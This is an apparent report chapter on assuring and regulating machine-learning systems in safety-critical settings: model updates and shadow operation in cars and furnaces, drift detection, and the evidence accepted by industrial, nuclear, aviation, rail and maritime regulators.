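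The difficulty is justifying *φ*. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only make the car brake more often, and needless braking is harmless, the new version should fail only where the old one would also have failed. A high *φ* is then reasonable, with some allowance for mistakes in the analysis. Engineers can't make this argument for a retrained network, because retraining can add mistakes as well as remove them.

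If developers instead point to a history of, say, 20 updates in a row that did no harm, the zero-failure rule shows only that fewer than about 14% of such updates are harmful. The developers would also have needed strong evidence about each of the 20 to know that it did no harm.

The exact form of the assessor's belief also matters. An assessor may believe that the new version is probably at least as safe as the old one, without believing that this holds however safe the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that more successes with the old version can then eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because a nearly perfect record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe and therefore harder to match.

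The 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applies this weaker belief to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with no change to its software. In the example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios reduce the summer testing needed by about 120 scenarios. That saving is modest, even though the example assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The numbers are invented to illustrate the method, and the paper leaves software updates for future work.

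### Trying out a new version

In regression testing, engineers rerun earlier tests on a new version to check that it still does what the old one did. Comparing total scores isn't enough for a network. Suppose the old network misses 200 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 150. The new network may have corrected 110 of the old mistakes and made 60 new ones. If most of the 60 are wheelchair users, the update has made the vehicle more dangerous for them.

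The Royal Statistical Society wants organisations to have a defined method for testing, before an updated model goes live, whether it matches the standard of the one it replaces. Fixing the method in advance helps because developers who choose a comparison after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the new model.

In shadow operation, the new model receives live data and computes its decisions, but the old one stays in control. Furnace engineers can compare a month of the new network's fuel settings with those the old network applied, at no risk to the tubes. They learn less about how the furnace would have behaved under the new network's control. If the new network's fuel settings are slightly too high every minute, the old network still keeps the temperature right, so the effects of those errors never build up.

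*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a car's safety monitor. If the monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the answer depends on the simulation. The same problem arises when a shadow model disagrees with the model in control. Shadow operation is more informative about perception, because later images often show whether an object was a pedestrian.

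In a staged release, a few vehicles receive the new version first. Suppose the new version has a defect that causes a serious crash once in 100,000 miles, and the company needs a week after the first crash to withdraw it. If all 1,000 vehicles in a fleet had the new version and each drove 100 miles a day, there would be about seven more crashes in that week. If only 20 vehicles had it, the expected number would be 0.14. A refinery with one furnace can limit the risk in a similar way by letting the new network change the fuel flow by only 1% at first.

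A staged release limits harm, but its early stages provide only weak evidence of safety. The 20 vehicles would take 50 days to drive 100,000 miles, and doing so without a serious crash would only be evidence that the serious-crash rate is below 30 per million miles. Salako and Muhammad cite work that ties each stage to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation, a formal version of the bootstrapping described earlier. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Waymo reassesses risks and readiness when it enters a new city or adds a new type of vehicle.

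### Changes that nobody made

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Drift detection compares recent data with a reference, such as the data from the last assessment. An out-of-distribution detector checks each input separately, so it can miss a slow change in which every reading looks normal.

Suppose a furnace sensor begins to read 1 degree low, and its readings normally differ from those of a second sensor by about 5 degrees in either direction. A single comparison can't reveal a shift this small, but the average of 400 independent comparisons can, because its standard error is only 0.25 degrees. If both sensors wear in the same way, the difference between them stays the same and comparing them won't reveal the drift.

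Developers can also make a network less sensitive to drift through their choice of training data. Adelard notes that more varied data might help the network handle later changes, although data concentrated on a plant's usual conditions might give better performance at first.

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but the decisions may be as good as before. The safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires are more direct, because each one tests a claim in the safety case. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the vehicle passes within a metre of a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. After an update, it does so eight times in 20,000 encounters. The claim allows an average of two, and at that rate eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 900 sets of 20,000 encounters, so the developers should reopen the claim.

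Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give an earlier warning. But if the vehicle counts them using its own vision network, it will leave out those involving pedestrians the network never detected. The developers need a separate source, such as a sample of video that people review.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

Updating a safety case by hand is slow and error-prone. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that would update it throughout a system's life. When a specification or proof result changes, software regenerates the part of the argument that depends on it. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or confidence in it fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, developers would sort the affected claims into valid,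 invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety.

Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the part for use during design. They demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario of a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. The software regenerates arguments from the results of one of their two verification tools, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand. Even a complete version could reopen only the claims whose dependencies somebody had recorded. If nobody had linked the windscreen to the claim about detecting pedestrians, replacing the windscreen would not trigger a review of that claim.

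Other recent work is also at an early stage. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a process for building a vehicle's safety argument, but leaves the operation phase, including data collection and updates, to future work. Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers version the specifications that connect a network to the rest of the system, and revise them along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. Their research agenda lists certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem.

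### Systems that keep learning

Most guidance assumes a fixed model because the evidence applies to a particular version. If a model learns continuously, each adjustment creates a new version, and the current version in a self-driving car may have driven only a few miles. Adelard would limit continuous learning to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable.

A learning network might save fuel on the furnace by adjusting several valves within fixed ranges. Engineers would first have to show that every combination of settings in those ranges is safe, then enforce the ranges with conventional equipment that the network cannot alter. They would also have to limit how quickly the settings can change, because rapid changes between safe settings could still make the temperature swing. They could not rely on a past count of demands on the trip, since what the network learns might lead it to cause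 more of them.

A car on a city street has no comparable safe range, because almost any combination of speed and steering is dangerous somewhere. A robot in an enclosed area might have one if it cannot harm anyone or damage anything there.

Where continuous learning is too hard to justify, developers can collect data in service, train a copy of the model elsewhere, test it, run it in shadow operation and release it as a new fixed version. The system adapts more slowly, but every version has a test record before it takes control.

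## What regulators of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites accept

At hazardous sites, AI drafts safety documents, inspects equipment, recommends settings and sometimes controls the process itself. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous survey in late 2024.

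About a quarter of the examples involved writing health and safety documents such as risk assessments, often with a language model. In a broader classification, 21% involved controlling equipment, but this includes warehouse forklifts and quarry vehicles as well as chemical processes. Respondents volunteered, mainly through LinkedIn, so these shares do not measure how common each use is across industry. For nearly a quarter of the computer vision entries, respondents answered "don't know" when giving the type of AI, which would make a safety case harder to prepare.

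A few of the systems perform a safety function or come close to it. One stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is in the danger zone. Another sets fill levels in a process plant and monitors for overpressure. Chambers and colleagues do not give a safety integrity level (SIL) for either system or say what other protection the equipment has.

Nuclear sites have been slower to adopt AI. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), knows of only limited examples in operation, particularly where AI supports safety-related functions. Adelard lists summarising plant data in answer to operators' questions as a possible application of language models.

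### An AI controller in a Japanese chemical plant

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used AI for direct control since 2022. Its owner, ENEOS Materials (formerly part of JSR), purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control could not achieve both aims. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, an automation company, now sets the valves.

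Engineers trained the AI controller on a simulator, then compared its decisions with past operating data and live readings (Yokogawa, 2022). According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), operators then spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The controller began operating the valves directly, within rule-based limits, only after this review. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

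In January and February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had worked across a 40°C range in outside temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026, it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

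The companies reported these results themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article. The results are good evidence that the controller is useful, but much weaker evidence of how rarely it could cause a dangerous event. Under the zero-failure rule, even four years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure would support only a claim of less than one such failure in about 16 months. The companies also do not report how often the interlocks had to act, which is the figure a safety engineer would most want.

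ENEOS Materials kept the same model after modifying the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa presents this as a sign of robustness. An assessor would need to know what the engineers modified and how they checked that the model still suited the plant.

### Who has to prove what

The EU's Seveso III Directive and Britain's Control of Major Accident HazardsRegulations require the operators of the most hazardous sites to submit a safety report showing that they have identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. These laws do not set a separate test for AI. If a refinery uses a neural network to control a furnace, its operator has to explain how the network could contribute to an accident and what would prevent the accident.

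HSE takes the same approach to AI in workplaces generally. Most of the law it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies to any technology. Employers must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, including cyberattacks, and reduce those risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE wants AI eventually to be managed like any other risk.

This gives operators freedom but little help in deciding how much evidence is enough. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. With support from the UK's AI Security Institute, it has examined how AI affects process safety at major-hazard sites. It is also studying whether people who rely on AI become worse at making safety decisions themselves. As part of that study, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers in the process industries to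 describe how they use AI.

The American approach depends more on required procedures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies its Process Safety Management standard to plants with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals. Operators must analyse the hazards of each process, review and update that analysis at least every five years, and write operating procedures. They do not have to submit a safety report for approval, but inspectors can ask for the records.

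The standard's rules on management of change are especially relevant to AI. Before changing a plant's technology, equipment or procedures, the operator must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and must inform and train the people affected. Operators can skip this only for a "replacement in kind", one that meets the original design specification. A new temperature sensor of the same type qualifies, but a retrained furnace network probably doesn't, because it can respond differently to the same readings even if its written specification stays the same.

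A plant can meet these procedural requirements and still have an unreliable network. The hazard analysis team might correctly note that the network could open the fuel valve too far, and list the furnace trip as the safeguard. Their analysis would then depend on the trip working, and would provide little evidence of how often the network makes that mistake.

### How much credit an ordinary controller can earn

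Regulators and operators judge good practice in shutdown systems against the process-industry standard IEC 61511. The standard calls for the shutdown system to be separate from ordinary control unless engineers build both to the same standard. This separation makes it easier to use AI in the controller, but limits how much safety the operator can claim for that controller.

*“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) describes how existing standards would apply to AI in the petroleum industry. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, wrote the report for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. The report is advice from a contractor and does not set Havtil's policy.

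If engineers have not developed a control function to a safety integrity level (SIL) or an equivalent standard, they must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years. This is close to the limit set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). For a safeguard that depends on a person acting, the standards recommend claiming at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

Suppose the furnace network has excellent test results, and its developers estimate one dangerous fault in 1,000 years. The refinery still has to assume about one in ten years, or slightly worse. If an operator catches nine out of ten faults, about one fault in 100 years gets through. Adding a separate trip that fails once in 100 demands reduces this to one in 10,000 years. The refinery cannot reach that figure by improving the network, because the standards do not allow it to claim a lower fault rate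 for the network.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can detect a fault independently of the network. Markussen and colleagues warn that bad data can mislead both, so the tenfold reduction disappears if the operator and the network rely on the same faulty sensor. The operator also needs a deep understanding of the process, which Markussen and colleagues say is usually more important than understanding how the AI works.

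They do not expect AI in dedicated safety functions in the near future. Havtil's rules refer to standards that set strict requirements for developing and checking safety software, and an AI developer would have to show that the system meets them. These functions also usually have simple logic, so there is less reason to use AI in them. Markussen and colleagues suggest that a possible first step would be to add AI to a function that only a person can activate today, since the person could still act if the AI missed the hazard.

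Markussen and colleagues worry most about control functions that become critical without anyone classifying them as safety functions. As automation increases, a drilling operation may depend on continuous decisions that no simple device can check. Suppliers of ordinary control software can choose their own development methods and computer hardware because a separate barrier is expected to catch dangerous failures. If no such barrier exists, these weak requirements are no longer justified. They recommend research into automatic ways of detecting unsafe conditions caused by AI, and common industry guidelines so that each company does not have to work out its own.

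### What nuclear regulators have agreed on

British nuclear law also sets goals. The operator has to write a safety case showing that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In April 2024, the regulator published a policy paper explaining how its approach fits the government's five principles for AI, which include safety, transparency and accountability (ONR, 2024).

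In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published a more specific paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. One regulator's approval of a use does not bind the other two.

The paper groups AI uses into four regions by how much the system does on its own and how serious its failure could be.

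| Region | Autonomy | Effect of failure on safety or security | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Small or none | Operators may have more flexibility |
| Two | High | Small or none | Keeping the model up to date and controlling changes |
| Three | Low | Potentially significant | Checking each output before anyone acts on it |
| Four | High | Potentially significant | The AI works properly, or a more robust system limits the effect of its failure |

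The same network could need very different evidence depending on how it is used. It belongs in region three if it helps engineers design a safety system, because they have time to check its work, but in region four if it continuously adjusts a reactor's control or protection, because a person may not be able to check its output in time.

A low-risk system can still affect safety indirectly. The regulators give the example of AI that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends doing some jobs less often. If the advice is wrong, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and places more demands on its safety systems. An operator who classified the AI only as a maintenance tool would miss this risk.

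For many uses, the regulators prefer the simplest technology that can do the job, or AI combined with a simple system that prevents the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. They also recommend several independent layers of protection. Where failure would be very serious, they say justifying any use of AI may be "very challenging".

Regulators do not refuse a system just because it could fail. For example, a robot could handle radioactive material inside a glove box, a sealed enclosure that people normally reach into through built-in gloves. The robot might damage the enclosure, but this risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of exposing workers to less radiation. The operator would have to compare the risks of using the robot with those of manual work, and design the system to recover if the robot failed.

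The joint paper also considers an AI adviser in a reactor control room. No standard covers this use specifically, so the operator would start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify the gaps, and add measures to fill them. This is a sensible start, but the hardest part will be showing that a trained network gives good advice.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, was also working out how its existing rules apply to AI. *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes the workshops as preparation for reviewing future AI applications. In the joint paper, the three agencies left open whether they would need new rules for AI, and said any new rules would go through each agency's usual process.

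### Britain's trial safety cases

ONR has tried out its approach in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies discuss how to justify a proposed system before anyone applies for permission to use it. In their report on a pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency said there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI (quoted in World Nuclear News, *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*).

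A second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results. It covered image recognition for finding defects in X-ray images of welds and for characterising nuclear waste, including separating intermediate-level from low-level waste. Both applications used fixed models, each trained on labelled examples for a single task.

The participants wrote mock safety cases with three main claims: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. They found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation. However, the report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. Either system's ability to meet the safety requirements would depend on its detailed design and use.

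The weld example shows how hard the second claim can be to support. Nuclear manufacturers make few defective welds, so developers have few examples for training or testing. By the zero-failure rule, a network must detect 299 defects without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. If one weld in 1,000 has a defect, developers would need images of about 300,000 welds to collect that many. ONR suggests considering artificial images or data from other industries, but developers would then have to show that the defects resemble those in nuclear welds.

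Human checking is more practical here than in a moving vehicle. An inspector can look again at an image in which the network has marked a crack, and ONR considers this easier than checking the varied output of a general-purpose generative model. But to find cracks the network missed, inspectors would also have to examine the unmarked images, or at least a sample of them, which would reduce the time the network saves.

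ONR also found that not every change needs complete revalidation, and recommended an impact assessment to decide which parts to repeat. This is compatible with Adelard's advice that any change to a model's data or training will probably require complete revalidation, if the impact assessment treats retraining as a major change. A new screen layout for the weld inspectors, for example, might need only a limited check.

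Companies cannot pass their legal responsibility to an AI supplier. ONR expects operators to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge what they are buying and how it might fail. Suppliers may be reluctant to share training data or detailed test results to protect their intellectual property, so ONR advises addressing this early. An operator that signs the contract first may have no right to the evidence its safety case needs.

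### Advice that ONR commissioned

The project took place alongside research that ONR commissioned from Adelard, the consultancy whose March 2026 report earlier sections drew on. Adelard recommends examining the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI, before analysing hazards in the AI component. It also recommends designing the system so that operators develop an appropriate level of trust in the AI. Adelard's companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests a programme of work for ONR. Adelard believes the programme's success also depends on research by the nuclear and AI industries, because AI technology is still immature.

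These are a contractor's recommendations, and ONR has not made them requirements. In its own summary of the research, ONR says that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It accepts that companies can deploy AI alongside other technology in a wide range of nuclear applications. It also sees signs that suitable safety and system design could make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some applications.

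Regulators in other countries are trying similar exercises. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes one in which participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear power plants in real time. These exercises help regulators and companies agree on what evidence to look for, but they do not produce the operating record a real safety case would need.

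### European rules for machinery

Manufacturers that supply machines to plant operators also have their own legal duties. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, covers equipment such as industrial robots. Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machinery themselves, but an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part in assessing safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour and perform a safety function. If a system with these characteristics is built into a machine, a notified body must take part in assessing that system.

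The wording clearly covers a safety system that continues learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model, whose behaviour evolved during training but no longer changes. A manufacturer whose robot uses a fixed network to detect people and stop would be wise to settle this early with a notified body. Independent assessment does not solve the technical problem, because the notified body also needs evidence that the network detects people reliably.

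The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act can apply to energy infrastructure as well as products, and Markussen and colleagues advise petroleum companies that are critical to Europe's gas supply to prepare for it. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Machinery manufacturers therefore have to prepare for the Machinery Regulation first.

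The table compares what the different authorities ask for and how far AI can go in practice.

| Authority or law | Evidence required | Evidence credited | Where AI stays out in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, at British major-hazard sites | Risk assessment, and a safety report at the most hazardous sites | Recognised good practice, with limited credit for ordinary control | Shutdown systems that need a SIL |
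| OSHA, at US chemical plants and refineries | Hazard analysis, operating procedures and management of change | Records of this work and of the plant's safeguards | No specific ban, but IEC 61511 favours separate, conventional shutdown systems |
| Havtil, in Norway's petroleum industry | Risk assessment and independent barriers | At best about one dangerous fault in ten years for ordinary control, and a tenfold reduction for human action | Dedicated safety functions, which DNV does not expect to use AI soon |
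| ONR, at British nuclear sites | A safety case showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Evidence about the whole system, including protection that does not use AI | Uses with severe consequences and no other effective protection |
| NRC and CNSC, at US and Canadian nuclear sites (2024 paper) | A demonstration of adequate risk control under each country's rules | Simple technology, independent layers and checks on the AI's output | Uses with severe consequences and no other effective protection |
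| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety components | The notified body's assessment | No ban, but manufacturers cannot approve these components alone |

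## What regulators of aircraft, trains and ships accept

Regulators of chemical and nuclear plants can require a conventional shutdown system and rely little on the AI for safety. An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, so aviation authorities have had to work out what evidence would justify relying on the AI itself. They also need that evidence early, because they have to approve a design before it enters service.

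The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published the most detailed answer so far. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by how work is divided between the AI and people. The table adds an example of each level.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting years of engine data for later study |
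| 1 | Assists a person | Warning a pilot about another aircraft |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Changing the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone with nobody watching |

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA also divides Level 3 by whether a person can override the AI. In it, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or above before 2035, and none before 2050 for AI that nobody can override.

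### Risk and reliance

EASA wants a developer's effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI, so the level alone does not determine how much evidence the developer needs.

Suppose a maintenance company uses a neural network to find cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an inspector fully and independently checks every photograph, the network may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its job. If the inspector checks only the photographs the network marks, the company is relying on the network for the rest and must qualify it to a level that matches the risk. Developers of aircraft software already follow a similar rule for conventional tools.

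The difference can be large. Suppose the network misses one crack in 50 and the inspector misses one in 20. If they work independently and the company acts on a crack that either of them finds, they miss one in 1,000. If the inspector sees only the photographs the network marks, and still misses one crack in 20 among those, about one in 14 gets through, compared with one in 20 for the inspector alone.

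The inspector's check also has to be independent in practice. The radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier made more mistakes when they saw a wrong suggestion, and an inspector who sees the network's marks first may do the same. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are a response to the EU's AI Act, whose general requirements EASA has to adapt to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects. The proposal covers AI up to Level 2, meaning systems that assist people or work with them.

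EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be and that it would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

Limiting how critical a system's function can be keeps the required failure rates closer to what tests can measure. Under the FAA guidance cited earlier, a "major" failure on a large aircraft, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, supporting that claim takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would log those hours in a year, but they would need 10,000 years to log enough to support the limit for a catastrophic failure.

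Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date for this second proposal, and AVweb's September article described it as still to come. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling.

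On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, the technical guidance behind the rules. According to EASA's announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. The comment period ended on 12 August. The draft shows developers what EASA may ask for, but the rules proposed in 2025 do not cover Level 3.

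### Which demands concern procedures

EASA's descriptions of its framework mix demands about how developers work with demands about how well the system performs. The table separates them.

| What EASA expects | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Define the system's function and operational domain | Procedure |
| Trace and label the data, and keep the datasets independent | Procedure |
| Control versions and document changes | Procedure |
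| Give people suitable training, alerts and a way to override the AI | Procedure and human-factors tests |
| Show that the data represent the conditions of use | Procedure and measurement |
| Show that the model performs its intended function well enough | Performance |
| Show that performance carries over to new data | Generalisation |
| Show that the model copes with abnormal conditions | Robustness |
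| Monitor performance indicators in service | Procedure and performance |

A developer with perfect records but a poor detector should therefore fail, which is an important difference from conventional aircraft software. But the developer has to work out what number would satisfy phrases such as "an appropriate level of performance". EASA expects that number to be clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment, so a developer would have to translate a limit on missed warnings per flight into an error rate for the network, as Pai did for runway signs.

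The first row of the table is difficult in practice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. For example, an aircraft's operating rules might specify daylight and good visibility, but the network's developers need limits on glare, contrast and the angle of the sun. If they leave out low sun over a wet runway, the data can meet every written requirement without preparing the network for an ordinary evening landing.

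The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a different objection. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. Applied literally, that test would exclude most neural networks, including ones that only give warnings. EASA is more flexible and requires only that the explanation suit the situation. A pilot who receives a traffic warning needs to know where the other aircraft is and when the detector is unreliable, but doesn't need to understand the network's weights.

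### A joint standard and the American approach

Companies will probably need an industry standard that explains how to meet EASA's objectives, as DO-178C does for conventional software. Since 2019, a joint committee has been working on one for SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

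The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that they aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Until then, developers of such systems will have EASA's draft guidance but no matching industry standard.

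EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "process standard". Following it should make a developer's evidence easier to review, but an assessor will still need the test results.

The FAA has published less detailed guidance. The principles in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance include starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap treats assuring "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, as a different problem from assuring "learning" AI, which changes in service. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since responsibility must stay with the people who build and use it. EASA agrees with much of this but has gone further in turning its principles into proposed rules.

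American applicants therefore have to settle more of the details project by project. The FAA and EASA are trying to keep their approaches close. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that the agencies' leaders will regularly review certification and flight-deck automation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that both agencies are still developing their guidance.

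### Waiting for the first approval

EASA can approve a product before finishing its general rules by writing a special condition. This is an extra requirement for a feature that the existing rules did not foresee. One such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), directs applicants to the agency's early guidance on machine learning.

The first products will probably be warning systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that alerts crews when they may run off the end of the runway, followed by one that detects other aircraft. Both are modest uses, because the pilot still flies the aircraft and has other ways to notice the danger.

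Forecasts of approval dates have not been reliable. In 2022, Daedalean, a Swiss company, planned to certify a camera-based traffic detector in 2023 and a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency in 2024. The company had worked with EASA on the W-shaped learning assurance process, so unfamiliarity with the agency's expectations is unlikely to explain the delay. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that an AI traffic detector might receive approval early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference names no approved product and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring.

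A first approval would show that a developer can satisfy the agency for a low-criticality system. It would be weak evidence about a system that flies the aircraft, because a pilot usually has time to act after a missed warning but may not after a wrong control command.

### Three routes to acceptance on the railway

European railways have no equivalent of EASA's AI rules. A company that makes a significant change to the railway must instead follow the EU's common safety method, in Regulation 402/2013. The company must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable by applying codes of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body must assess this work.

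A code of practice is a widely recognised set of rules for controlling a hazard, such as an established standard for brakes. Suppose a company replaces the driver's view of the track with cameras and a neural network that detects obstacles. The company can use existing codes for the brakes and the ordinary software, but the network's main hazard is failing to detect a person on the line, and no established code covers how to build a network that does this reliably.

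A reference system is an existing system with a good safety record, similar functions and similar operating conditions. Driverless metros have good records, but most run on closed tracks designed to keep people out, so they do not have to recognise a cow or a fallen tree. Human drivers do this on main lines, but they are difficult to use as a reference because nobody has precise figures for how often they miss obstacles, and a neural network may miss things that any driver would see.

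The remaining method is explicit risk estimation, in which the company estimates how often the hazard will lead to harm. For technical failures that could directly cause an accident, the regulation sets design targets of at most one failure in a billion operating hours if many people could die, and one in ten million if the accident would affect only a few people and kill at least one. By the zero-failure rule, showing from operation alone that a system meets the second target would take 30 million hours without a failure.

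Staged or simulated encounters could shorten this, as they can for driverless cars, but the estimate would again depend on how realistic the encounters were and how often people really appear on the line.

A network on a train has a harder task than one in a car because it must detect obstacles from farther away. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop. At that distance, an adult is about five pixels tall in an image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Often neither a driver nor a network can prevent the collision, so a fair comparison of the two should count only the cases where early detection would help.

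### Driverless trains in Western Australia

Rio Tinto, a mining company, avoided most of this problem with AutoHaul, its system of driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia. Australia's rail safety regulator accredited it in May 2018, and it made its first delivery that July. The trains carry no passengers and run on the company's own remote network. Rio Tinto upgraded the public level crossings and fitted them with cameras, and staff in Perth monitor the trains from about 1,500 km away.

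The safety argument therefore depends mainly on controlling the track and its surroundings, so there is little need for a neural network that can recognise whatever might be on the track. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar approach for shuttles, which would run on a separate track.

By the end of 2018, Rio Tinto reported that the trains had safely covered more than a million kilometres. At an average of 40 km/h, that is about 25,000 hours, so the zero-failure rule would support a claim of less than one serious accident in about 8,300 hours. In May 2024, a driverless train hit broken-down wagons on the line and derailed, without injuring anyone. AutoHaul shows that driverless freight trains can work over long distances, but it provides little evidence about learned obstacle detection on a busy passenger line.

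### Ships and the companies that certify them

International shipping rules assume that a ship has a crew on board, so the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. The code sets goals, such as safe navigation, without prescribing the technology. Every ship must still have a human master who is responsible for it, though the master may be ashore.

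Under the timetable the IMO agreed in June 2025, it would adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026 and a mandatory version by July 2030. The mandatory version would take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code does not bind states under international law, and an owner who wants to run an autonomous ship needs the agreement of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

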